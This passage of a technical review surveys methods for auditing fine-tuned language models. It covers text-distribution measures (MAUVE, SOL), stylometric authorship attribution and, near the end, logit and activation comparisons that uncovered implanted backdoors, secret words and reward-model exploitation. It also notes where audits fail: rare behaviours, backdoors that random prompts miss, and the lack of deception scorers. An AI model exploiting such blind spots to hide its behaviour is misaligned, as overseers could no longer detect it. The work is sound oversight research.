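Comparing the cluster shares measures only the first term on the right. If sound programs and programs with a security flaw fall into the same cluster, replacing one with the other doesn't change the score. A rare behaviour is also unlikely to get its own cluster. If it appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 answers contains half an example on average, which is less than the one imaginary text that some versions of the method add to every cluster to avoid zeros.

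### Where MAUVE's success came from

MAUVE agreed with human judgements of text quality better than earlier measures did, and its inventors credited this to its new divergence curve. Pimentel and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the formula and the representation separately. They compared human web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, each sampled with two methods. They used five formulas, including KL in both directions, Jensen–Shannon and MAUVE's own curve. They applied each formula to clusters and to probabilities of the text itself, estimated from short sequences of words.

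All five formulas agreed better with human judgements when applied to clusters, and reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon did slightly better than MAUVE's curve. But a text's probability according to the clusters correlated negatively with the probability the model actually gave it. The clusters were therefore a poor approximation of the string-level divergence that MAUVE was supposed to estimate, and using them measured something else that happened to match human judgements better.

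In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) disagree that the method works because of its clusters. They replaced the clustering with four other ways of estimating the divergence from embeddings, and at the best settings all four ranked the systems in almost the same order as the original. They argue instead that the method needs a good embedding. The following figures are rank correlations with human judgements of how human-like the text was, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

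| Representation | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 |
| Averaged vectors for individual words | 0.928 |
| Shared three-token sequences | 0.500 |
| Shared subsequences with gaps | 0.286 |
| Probabilities from language models, without embeddings | 0.371 |

Both teams found that the choice of divergence measure has little effect on how text generators rank. In the 2023 experiments, six alternatives, including Jensen–Shannon and total variation, produced rankings that correlated with MAUVE's at 0.99 or higher. Franca and Tong compared 16 generators using five embedding models and four measures, including MAUVE, MMD and a form of Wasserstein distance. For any one embedding model, the four measures gave nearly identical rankings, with an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the embedding model, however, moved one generator from second place to ninth.

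A representation can match human judgement on one set of systems while missing a difference that any reader would notice. Averaged word vectors scored highly, but averaging ignores word order, so this version of MAUVE can't distinguish a text from the same words in random order. It still ranked the eight systems well because none of them produced scrambled text. All these tests also compare machine text with human text and measure agreement with human judgements of quality, whereas a model with a hidden goal may write excellent prose.

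### What the clusters keep and what they drop

Pimentel and colleagues investigated which features of a text determine its cluster. They labelled each cluster with the most common category among its training texts, then used these labels to classify new texts. With enough clusters, this worked for the sentiment of reviews, even when the clusters came from general web text. It worked for author and topic only when the clusters came from a collection in which authors or topics were a main difference between texts. The embeddings contained information about author and topic, but clustering general web text did not group texts by either.

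MAUVE's clustering could help or hurt an audit. It forms clusters from the two samples it is comparing, so a large difference between the models tends to determine where the boundaries fall. If the models differ mainly in tone, the clusters will probably reflect tone and may not separate responses by a smaller difference in advice.

The team also altered human texts and measured how far each alteration moved them from other, unaltered human texts:

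- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. Cluster-based measures rated the result as closer to human text than GPT-2's fluent output.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect.
- Exchanging the first halves of different texts, which makes them incoherent, clearly increased the divergence.
- Removing all common function words, or shuffling the words, made the texts look completely different.

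So clusters ignore some differences in style, but not length. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of artificial counselling data, split real counselling messages at their median length and compared the short half with the long half. The MAUVE score was only 0.060, even though both halves were real. Short and long messages presumably also differ in content, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor who used MAUVE on Kempf and colleagues' risky-advice model should expect a very low score whatever the advice, because the model's answers are much shorter.

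### How stable the score is

MAUVE scores also depend on settings unrelated to either model, such as the number of clusters and the embedding. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, reports a score of 0.995 for a control sample of real text with 16 clusters, 0.984 with 32 and 0.931 with 64. In a test with only 64 different texts, each repeated to fill a sample of 512, the same increase in clusters lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.018. Two reasonable choices of embedding can also give very different scores for identical text. One selection of texts scored 0.956 with the embedding of the last token and 0.430 with the average over all tokens, though part of this gap is by design because the texts were selected using averaged embeddings.

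Small samples make the models look more alike. Every generator that Franca and Tong tested had a higher MAUVE score with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one dropped from fourth to eighth as the sample grew. An auditor therefore can't compare a MAUVE score with a published one unless both used the same sample size, number of clusters and embedding.

Still, MAUVE detects gross failures that simpler scores miss. Franca and Tong wrote a program that loops through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. Its output beat nearly all the trained generators on a popular measure of how predictable a text is to another language model, but its MAUVE score was only 0.004.

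MAUVE's reliance on the last token is a more serious problem for audits. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, compared two sizes of the same text generator, using texts of up to 1,024 tokens. MAUVE was largely measuring how the texts ended. When the researchers removed the final eight tokens from every text, the gap between the two MAUVE scores shrank from 0.168 to 0.024, and the share of the larger model's texts ending with a full stop fell from 54.1% to 2.7%.

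### The sliced Wasserstein alternative

Kornhardt and colleagues propose a replacement, SOL (sliced optimal transport for language). It uses the embedding of every token rather than clusters, so each text becomes a cloud of points instead of a single point. Comparing two collections of clouds by ordinary optimal transport would take far too much computation, but the problem is easy in one dimension. To find the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of numbers, a program sorts both sets and pairs their numbers in order.

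"Slicing" reduces the problem to many one-dimensional ones. SOL projects all the points onto a random line, which turns each text into a sorted list of numbers. It then combines each list into a single number using random weights. Each collection of texts is now a set of numbers, and SOL sorts the two sets and measures the distance between them. It repeats this with many random lines and weights, usually 1,024 of each, averages the squared distances and takes the square root.

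If the embedding model never gives two different texts the same embedding, SOL is zero only when the two samples are identical. It is also much less sensitive than MAUVE to sample size. On the eight GPT-2 systems from the original MAUVE study, SOL's correlation with human rankings of human-likeness was 0.881, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE with the same embedding model. Swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking can change the correlation by 0.024, so this difference is negligible. Replacing GPT-2 with a newer embedding model, Dream, raised SOL's correlation to 0.952, so here too, changing the representation helped more than changing the measure.

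SOL's sensitivity to position also depends on the embedding model. The team shuffled a fifth of the tokens in either the first or the last 5% of each text and compared the result with other real texts. The table shows how much each change raised the score compared with unshuffled text.

| Embedding model | Rise after shuffling the beginning | Rise after shuffling the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 1% |
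| OLMo-2-1B | 135% | 5% |
| Dream-7B | 80% | 85% |

With GPT-2 and OLMo, SOL has the opposite bias to MAUVE and is almost insensitive to changes at the end of a text. These models process text from left to right, so a change at the beginning affects the embeddings of all later tokens, while a change at the end affects few. With Dream, which processes text in both directions, SOL responds about equally to both changes. In the earlier laptop example, the advice to buy a new device came in the final clause. Shuffling tokens is a cruder change than altering advice, but SOL with GPT-2 could easily give that clause too little weight, and MAUVE could give it too much.

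Embedding models designed to capture meaning are less sensitive to small changes in wording. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 but by only 2% to 6% with three such models. They consider this low sensitivity a defect because they want to detect any deterioration in the text. An auditor looking for a change of disposition might prefer a representation that ignores small changes in wording, as long as it still distinguishes good advice from bad.

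A sensitive distance also registers changes that involve no training. The team sampled text from one GPT-2 model at different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, and compared it with human web text. SOL was 0.99 at the normal temperature and 2.90 at a lower one, although the model's weights were the same.

### Testing a measure before trusting it

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, had a similar problem with measures of how alike two collections are. In *Comparing Corpora* (2001), Adam Kilgarriff proposed testing such measures on known-similarity corpora, which are made by mixing two kinds of text, A and B, in known proportions (100% A, 90% A and 10% B, and so on). The correct distance between any two mixtures is unknown, but it is often clear which of two distances should be smaller. For example, pure A must be closer to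 the mixture with 10% B than to the mixture with 50% B. The tester counts how many of these comparisons the measure gets right. Of the measures Kilgarriff tried, one based on the chi-squared statistic, which compares observed word counts with expected ones, did best.

Kornhardt and colleagues tested SOL in much the same way. Their reference collection was half world news and half sport. They gradually removed the sport articles from a second collection and, in a separate test, gradually added business and technology articles. SOL rose steadily in both cases. This confirms that it detects when topics are added or removed, but the same sensitivity could distract auditors who are looking for a change of disposition.

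An auditor could build such mixtures from the answers of a base model and a model organism, but a measure could put them in the correct order by length alone, because the risky-advice model's answers are much shorter. A more useful test would add two sets of mixtures. The first would mix the base model's answers with shorter versions that give the same advice. The second would mix them with versions that change the advice but keep the same length and tone. If the score rises as steeply in the first set as in the second, a high score on a suspect model is no evidence of a changed disposition.

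Whether a measure passes this stricter test would depend mainly on the representation, since a formula can only change how much a rare difference counts relative to a common one. To separate a goal from a manner of speaking, the auditor needs a representation or a label that already distinguishes them. With such a label, simple counting can be enough. In the running example, a label for security flaws would apply to about ten of 100,000 random answers from the fine-tuned model, compared with an expected 0.1 from the base model, and the bullet points would not affect the count. But the auditor would first have to think of looking for security flaws, and then check every answer reliably.

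## How does authorship attribution separate style from content?

An auditor who needs a representation that separates style from content can look to stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Its main task is authorship attribution, working out which of several candidates wrote an anonymous text. A program measures texts that each candidate is known to have written, learns what distinguishes the candidates, and applies this to the anonymous text. In a related task, authorship verification, the program decides whether the same person wrote two texts.

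In both tasks, a program that seems to recognise an author may only be recognising the subject. Suppose one critic in a collection of film reviews writes only about action films. A program could accurately identify her reviews from words such as "explosion" without learning anything about how she writes, so it would fail to recognise her review of a musical.

The resulting errors can be large. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023) describes an experiment with fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing fictional worlds. Researchers tested classifiers on each author's stories set in worlds absent from that author's training stories. The accuracy of one classifier, which counted three-character sequences, fell from 100% to 44.6%.

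### Counting small words

One early way to separate style from content was to count function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "upon". Writers need them whatever the subject, and probably choose them with little thought. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to study the Federalist Papers, a series of essays from 1787–88 in favour of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had both claimed some of the same essays, and the word counts pointed to Madison. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) describes this as the first computational work on attribution.

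Naive Bayes treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For each word, it compares how probable the observed count would be for each candidate author and takes the logarithm of the ratio, then adds up the results across words. The total is a log ratio like the one that KL divergence averages, but here it includes only words that give little information about the subject.

John Burrows proposed another simple measure, Delta, in 2002. For each of the n most frequent words in a collection, the analyst finds its average frequency μ and its standard deviation σ across the texts. A word's frequency f in a particular text then becomes a standardised score:

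z = (f − μ) / σ

The Delta between texts A and B is the average absolute difference between their scores:

Δ(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

The following example uses three words and invented frequencies per 1,000 words.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Candidate A | Candidate B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 31 |
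| upon | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

For candidate A, the three differences from the disputed text are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so Delta is 0.33. For candidate B they are 0.2, 0.8 and 3, so Delta is 1.33, and the analyst would choose A. Standardising gives "upon" the same weight as "the". The raw frequency differences add up to 9 for A and 7.5 for B, so using them would have favoured B, because "the" is so common that it dominates the sum.

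Function words carry information about authors. In an experiment that Wang cites, eight Dutch literature students wrote on the same topics in the same genres. In 81.5% of cases, the frequencies of 60 function words were enough to tell which of two students had written a text. A list of 50 function words and eight punctuation marks raised this to 88.1%.

But function words also vary with topic. George Mikros and Eleni Argiri tested this in 2007 with Greek newspaper articles by two authors who each wrote about culture and politics. Wang reports that four of the ten frequent function words they examined differed significantly by topic. Sentence length didn't differ by topic overall, but the author with the longer sentences on one topic had the shorter ones on the other. An analyst who compared the two authors only on politics would have been wrong about whose sentences were longer on culture.

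Mikros and Argiri then kept only 22 measures that appeared topic-neutral. With these, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, about chance, while its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. Separating style from content can therefore work well, at least for two authors and two topics, but the researchers first had to check each measure against topic labels.

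### Masking the subject

An analyst can also hide the words that reveal the subject and pass the rest of the text to any attribution method. Efstathios Stamatatos's text distortion method keeps a fixed number of the most frequent English words and replaces the others with asterisks. Halvani and Graner (2020) object in *POSNoise* that this discards useful information about grammar. Their method keeps the function words, contractions and linking phrases on a list, and replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech, such as noun or verb. Both methods keep the punctuation.

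| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Regarding the lexicon, the model allows for clusters. |
| Text distortion | `* the *, the * * for *.` |
| POSNoise | `Regarding the #, the # Ø for #.` |

Halvani and Graner applied six verification methods to seven collections of text, including chat logs, scientific papers and novels. POSNoise gave higher accuracy than text distortion in 34 of the 42 combinations of method and collection. Text distortion kept 170 words in this comparison. It did better when it kept more, but the extra words included "system", "data" and "information", and the team suspected that accuracy improved because these words reveal the subject matter.

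Comparing two masks doesn't show whether masking helps at all. According to Wang, accuracy was lower with POSNoise than with unmasked text in most cases. This is hard to interpret because the mask may have removed a misleading clue about the topic or a real writing habit, such as preferring "begin" to "commence".

The effect of masking depends partly on the test. Wang reports that text distortion raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the training and test articles came from different sections of the *Guardian*, and from 39.4% to 58.9% when they came from different genres. On another collection, in which the subject stayed the same, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%.

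Accuracy also depends on which words are hidden. In another experiment with *Guardian* articles on different topics, hiding only proper nouns raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.3%, while hiding only common nouns left it almost unchanged. On film reviews, hiding common nouns lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. Names of people and places seem the safest words to hide, since they reflect the subject far more than the writer's habits.

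Most of these gains come from methods that count words or characters. The fixed masks in Wang's survey generally made results worse for neural networks trained to recognise authors. One research team got better results than with unmasked text, but only with a mask learned from data.

### Counting topic errors separately

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a method fails. Altakrori and colleagues designed the topic confusion task to distinguish errors caused by topic from other errors. In the training data, one group of candidate authors writes only about one topic, for example politics, and a second group only about another, for example society. In the test data, the groups swap topics.

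A classifier that had learned only topics would attribute every test article to someone in the wrong group, because the first group now writes about the second group's earlier topics. If the classifier ignored topics but couldn't distinguish two similar styles, it would wrongly attribute articles to authors in both groups.

The team used 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors on four topics. Each run included 12 authors, six per group, and the team averaged the results over 100 arrangements of authors and topics. The last column below, calculated from the team's averages, gives the share of wrong attributions that went to an author in the other group. Random errors would go there 55% of the time, because six of the 11 wrong authors are in that group.

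| What the classifier uses | Correct | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Share of errors in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 stylometric measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| Word sequences after masking | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 66% |
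| Masked words, stylometric measures and parts of speech | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 60% |
| A BERT language model for each author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 83% |
| Random guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

The stylometric measures and the word sequences are almost equally accurate but fail for different reasons. The errors of the stylometric measures are distributed across the groups almost at random, so topic caused few of them. These measures capture too little of each author's style. Word sequences capture more of it but also vary with topic.

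The results are also better evidence for masking than accuracy is. Masking infrequent words cut errors in the other group from 29.6% to 15.3% and left errors within the same group at 7.9%, so it removed a lot of topic information without making authors on the same topic harder to tell apart.

Two of these methods scored almost the same on an ordinary cross-topic test, which uses new topics without swapping them between authors. Part-of-speech sequences scored 71.0% and the BERT models 71.1%. But when the topics were swapped, the BERT models made more than twice as many errors in the other group as part-of-speech sequences did. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that BERT gives similar representations to words such as "color" and "colour" because they mean the same thing. That is useful for most purposes, but it discards a clue to whether the author uses American or British spelling.

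### Training on the same conversation

A neural network can also learn to ignore topic if its training examples make topic useless. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, did this with posts from the discussion site Reddit. Each training example contains three posts:

- A₁, the anchor
- A₂, another post by the same author
- B, a contrast post by a different author

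The network turns each post into an embedding, and training moves A₁ closer to A₂ than to B. With d for the distance between two embeddings, training reduces the loss

max(0, d(A₁, A₂) − d(A₁, B) + 0.5)

The loss is zero once B is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than A₂ is. The network can often achieve this by detecting a difference in subject if B comes from a random conversation, but not if B replies to the same discussion as A₁.

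The team also trained networks on pairs of posts instead of triples and got similar results. The table gives the figures for pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of posts by the same author gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair by different authors, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Source of contrast posts in training | AUC, random test posts | AUC, same forum | AUC, same conversation |
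|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on Reddit | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same forum | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The network trained on random contrasts scores highest on the easiest test but does little better than guessing on the hardest, because much of its apparent skill came from topic. Training on contrasts from the same conversation lowers the score on the easiest test, but the score is then nearly the same on all three tests.

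Wegmann and colleagues used STEL, a test based on known differences in style, to find out what the embeddings had captured. The network has to match two sentences to two anchors by style, for example by pairing the informal sentence with the informal anchor and the formal sentence with the formal anchor. The two sentences say the same thing in different styles, so the network cannot match them by content.

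A harder version of the test sets style against content. Suppose the anchor is "gonna be late, sorry!!" The network has to pick which of two sentences is closer to it, "dunno where my keys are lol", which shares its style, or "I apologise, but I shall be late", which shares its content. Before any training on authors, the language model picked the style match only 5% of the time. Training with random contrasts raised this to 24%. Training with contrasts from the same conversation gave the best result, 42%, but that network still picked the content match more often.

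The average hides large differences between kinds of style. The best network chose style over content 69% of the time for formality but only 4% of the time for contractions, such as "don't" in place of "do not". In the original STEL test, it had matched contractions correctly 99% of the time. The embedding therefore contained information about contractions, but differences in content had a much larger effect on the distance.

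Conversation control also leaves some clues from content. As Wegmann and colleagues point out, if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person probably didn't write both. When they clustered posts by embedding, the clearest patterns were in punctuation, capital letters, line breaks and apostrophe type. Some of these may reflect a writer's keyboard or phone as much as their habits.

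### Separate encoders for style and content

A single embedding has to hold everything the network retains about a text, so style and content can easily mix. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes EAVAE, a system with one encoder for style and another for content. It trains in two stages.

In the first stage, a style encoder learns to group documents by author, using 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. For difficult contrasts, a keyword search finds documents by other authors that share many of the same words.

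In the second stage, each document passes through both encoders, which produce a style code and a content code. A generator tries to reconstruct the document from the two codes. It also compares pairs of codes, deciding whether two style codes come from the same author and whether two content codes concern similar subjects, and it has to explain each answer in words. The training pairs include documents by one author on different subjects and documents by different authors on similar subjects. The total loss is

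reconstruction error + β₁ × KL(style) + β₂ × KL(content) + λ × comparison error

Each KL term measures how far a code's distribution is from a standard bell curve, which limits how much information the code can carry. The weights β₁, β₂ and λ set the balance between the terms.

Man and colleagues tested EAVAE on documents from five kinds of website, including board-game reviews, do-it-yourself instructions and science questions. The system ranked possible matches for each document, and the correct author appeared among the top eight 72.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method tested. Part of the gain came from using a larger language model and more data, since the first stage alone reached 52.7%. Separate encoders also made a substantial difference, since a version of the second stage with one shared encoder reached only 58.3%. On a fan-fiction benchmark, however, EAVAE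 scored 66.2%, the same as a method from 2021.

These results show how well the system identifies authors, but they don't directly measure how much content remains in the style code. Man and colleagues assume that the two codes are independent given the document, but that assumption alone would still allow both codes to record the topic. The comparison task discourages this by rewarding style codes that match across an author's subjects and differ between authors on the same subject.

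### Scoring a transfer of style

Another approach uses an existing language model, without any training on authors. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, compare two texts in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites both texts in a neutral style.
2. A second model receives the neutral and original versions of the first text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the second text.
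3. The researchers record the average log probability that this model gives to each token of the original second text.

The neutral version already supplies most of the content, so the example should help mainly by showing a style. If the same person wrote both texts, the original second text should become more probable. In symbols, with N(t) for the neutral version of a text t, the score is

log P(t₂ | N(t₂), t₁, N(t₁))

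Some texts are harder to predict than others, whichever example the model is given. For verification, the team therefore either subtracts log P(t₂ | N(t₂)), the score without an example, or compares the score with those from examples by other writers. Subtracting gives a log ratio again, but both probabilities come from the same language model, one computed with the example and one without.

With an eight-billion-parameter model, the method chose the correct author of English fan fiction 89.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best trained encoder. Its advantage was smaller in one verification benchmark of Reddit posts, but grew when topic gave less help. Where topics varied, the largest version had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, of 84.4%, compared with 83.5% for the best trained encoder. In the hardest test, which controlled for topic, the scores were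 68.7% and 65.0%.

Wegmann and colleagues' encoder scored highest among these baselines in the hardest test. It had scored only 70.2% where topics varied, and controlling for topic lowered its score by about five points. A multilingual encoder fell from 81.7% in the easy test to 49.8%. This is good evidence that contrasts from the same conversation reduce reliance on topic, even though they make a network look worse on easier tests.

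Miralles-González and colleagues do not claim that a neutral style exists. Asking for a paraphrase worked about as well as asking for a neutral style, while rewriting everything in the style of Shakespeare worked less well. Content can still affect the score because any detail the paraphrase leaves out can count as style. The team considers it an open question whether style and content can be fully separated.

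### Benchmarks that leak topic

A benchmark labelled cross-topic may not control for topic. In 2024, Jitkapat Sawatphol and colleagues examined one such benchmark for fan-fiction verification. According to Wang, they built a model called TopicFit that used only content-bearing words. It should have performed poorly if topic didn't help, but it reached an AUC of 0.96. Some training and test texts were also very close in topic, with similarity scores as high as 0.971.

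The researchers then rebuilt the split to control topic similarity. On a combined score, the content-only model fell from 0.874 to 0.852, while a model based on character sequences barely changed, from 0.927 to 0.926. Topic had therefore helped somewhat more on the original split, but the content-only model still reached an AUC of 0.95 on the new one. One explanation is that topic still helped identify authors in the new split. Another is that content words also reflect style, since preferring "terrific" to "great" is a writing habit. Wang treats such a high score as a reason to check a benchmark, not as proof that it measures only topic.

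Parallel Bible translations can be used to test whether a classifier has learned style or content, because the same passages exist in several styles. Wang reports an experiment in which one classifier was trained on data where content perfectly predicted the style label. It scored 94.9% when that link held and 55.3% when it was broken, with chance at 50%. A second classifier, trained on data where content gave no help, scored 87.4% and 86.7% in the same two conditions. Both classifiers could have learned the style differences, but the first had mostly learned the content.

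Removing topic may still leave other differences between the situations in which texts were written. In an experiment with 21 American students, attribution was 94% accurate when the training data lacked the test topic, but 82% accurate when it lacked the test genre. Jack Grieve compared two columnists who wrote for the same newspaper and found that function words distinguished them largely because they argued differently. One told stories about people and past events, while the other explained ideas in dense noun phrases. Grieve interprets such differences as slight variations in register, the kind of language that suits a situation, rather than as a personal fingerprint. On this view, a text without topical words would still reflect what its author was trying to do.

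### Identifying language models

The same methods can identify which language model wrote a text. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, describes an earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, that gave six models the openings of human texts and asked them to continue. A classifier based on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features correctly picked the writer, out of a human and the six models, 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did. Two versions of GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

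Abbas then tested whether Wegmann and colleagues' encoder could pick out the human continuation of a text, although nobody had trained it for this. The encoder chose whichever continuation was closer in style to the human opening. It was right 81.5% of the time against GPT-4o's continuations, while GPT-4o was right 67.7% of the time when asked to judge.

The two methods did well on different kinds of text. The encoder scored 100% on podcast transcripts but only 55% on academic articles, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 73% on the academic articles and 96% on fiction, but only 33% on the transcripts, where it usually picked its own text as the human one. Transcription may partly explain the encoder's perfect score, because the opening and the human continuation come from the same transcript and share its conventions.

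Classifiers can also distinguish closely related models. In one study that Wang cites, a classifier used the style of computer code to tell GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy. Comments in the code were the strongest clue, but some of the difference remained after the researchers removed them. A classifier can recognise a model this way even if its programs do the same things as another model's.

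How much of this signal survives rewriting depends on what the classifier has learned. In a study of essays by different language models, ordinary text classifiers identified the source with 0.900 accuracy, while a method based on the structure of each essay's argument scored 0.660 to 0.810. When the researchers paraphrased the essays, or translated them into French or Turkish and back, the second method did better by up to 27 percentage points. In another study of 928 books in six languages, every method performed worse when the subject area, author or language changed.

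A signal that survives rewriting may reflect content rather than style. In an experiment with human authors, heavy rewriting by a language model reduced one encoder's accuracy in attributing blog posts by 66.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on Reuters news articles. Each Reuters journalist covered a fixed subject, and the researchers concluded that attribution had relied on subject all along.

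More text can make a weak stylistic signal detectable. Wang describes detectors that use style to distinguish machine text from human text. Attacks that disguised the machine's style always succeeded when the detector had only one document, but with five or more documents from each source, machine and human text became distinguishable again.

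## Which comparisons have found hidden behaviour?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base often reveals hidden behaviour. Researchers have recovered secret topics, preferences and backdoors this way, sometimes from unrelated text. Their methods either measure one behaviour that an auditor has chosen in advance or record which tokens, prompts or answers differ most. None of them uses the model's total divergence from the base, so these successes don't support that score as a measure of implanted intent.

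### Testing one chosen behaviour

An auditor who already knows which behaviour to worry about can ignore all other differences. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this situation in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. An approved model and a later version of it answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test then compares the two distributions of scores. If the later version uses more bullet points, the result doesn't change unless the bullet points affect the toxicity scores.

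The test works like a series of bets, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. A small neural network learns from earlier answers which scores are typical of which model, and bets on the next ones. Each prompt multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the old and new models' answers, φ is the network's output (always between −½ and ½), and ε is the amount of change the auditor is willing to tolerate. If the models differ by no more than ε, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore report a change as soon as it does, without fixing the number of prompts beforehand. If the bets increase the stake by a steady 1% per prompt, this takes about 300 prompts.

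Richter and colleagues tried the test on versions of Llama 3 from which they had removed the safety training. When they set it to tolerate no change, it caught almost 80% of cases within 2,000 answers, even for the versions closest to the original, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

A detected shift can still be a side effect. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary language tasks, which raised the average toxicity score. The most toxic of these models, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, scored higher than a model that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less. The test correctly detects the change in toxicity, but it can't show whether anyone intended it.

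Richter and colleagues did not design the test for backdoors, which random prompts would rarely set off. The test also needs a reliable scoring program, and nobody has a good one for behaviours such as deception.

### Counting the tokens that training favours

Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method for auditors with no particular suspicion, uses logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The simplest version has four steps:

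1. Run both models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and read the most frequent ones.

In a model fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. If no other logit changed, a rise of that size would make an unlikely token about 19 times as probable. But if the base model had given "cake" a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence at that position would be only about 0.00004 nats. KL weights each token by its probability, so a change to an unlikely token barely affects it, even if the change occurs at almost every position. Diff Mining finds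 the change because it counts how often the change occurs. Taking the mean or median of the logit differences instead gave noisy or empty results.

The team also tried the method on Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama model, which had learned to exploit 52 fictional errors of reward models. The token "AI" appeared in the list at about 60% of positions. "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic" each appeared at 11% to 15%, and all three relate to specific errors. One such error is that reward models prefer answers that give a chemical element's atomic number. The top tokens related to about a third of the 52 errors. Other reference texts produced tokens related to more of the errors. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match an error about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches one about probabilities.

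Matching tokens to errors is much easier with the list of errors at hand. "Math", "Tech" and "poetry" also count as matches, but an auditor without the list might have ignored them. Even "chocolate" only names a topic, and doesn't show that the model puts chocolate in omelettes or that it does so because it expects a reward model to approve. The tokens do give the auditor a useful initial list of subjects to ask about.

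Diff Mining can also separate several changes. It puts the logit increases into a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as W × H, the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W shows how strongly each group appears at each position.

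The team tested this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about two topics, cake baking and comments in Python code. It asked for five groups:

- The first contained words for cakes and baking, in English and Chinese.
- The second contained mostly words related to code, such as "Script".
- The third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the training documents.
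- The fourth consisted mostly of lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese.
- The fifth contained miscellaneous words that shared a pattern of spacing and capitalisation.

Three of the five groups reflect how the text looks rather than what it is about. The factorisation separates the capitalised headings from the cakes, so an auditor can set the headings aside, but it doesn't show which groups are harmless.

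The simple version of Diff Mining also picks up style. Other researchers had trained a model to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile". The top tokens for this model included "selfies" and "photographers", but many of the others were dashes attached to common words such as "you" and "it".

Finding where two models differ isn't enough to reveal hidden behaviour. Kempf and colleagues also located individual differences, using fork tokens, but ranked them with a formula that favoured formatting. Diff Mining looks for small changes that recur in unrelated text, which suits a model that has a general bias towards the subject it was trained on.

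### Reading the direction of a change

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for the same kind of bias inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use. The team's method, the Activation Difference Lens, works like this:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text.
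2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the base model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the samples.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and see which words come out.
4. Add a multiple of the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates what training changed.

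The average from the second step is a vector, so it has a direction as well as a size. Zhong and Raghunathan kept only the size of the activation difference, and could not tell a backdoor from ordinary safety training. The direction can reveal the subject of the training. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, the words read from the direction included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team amplified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

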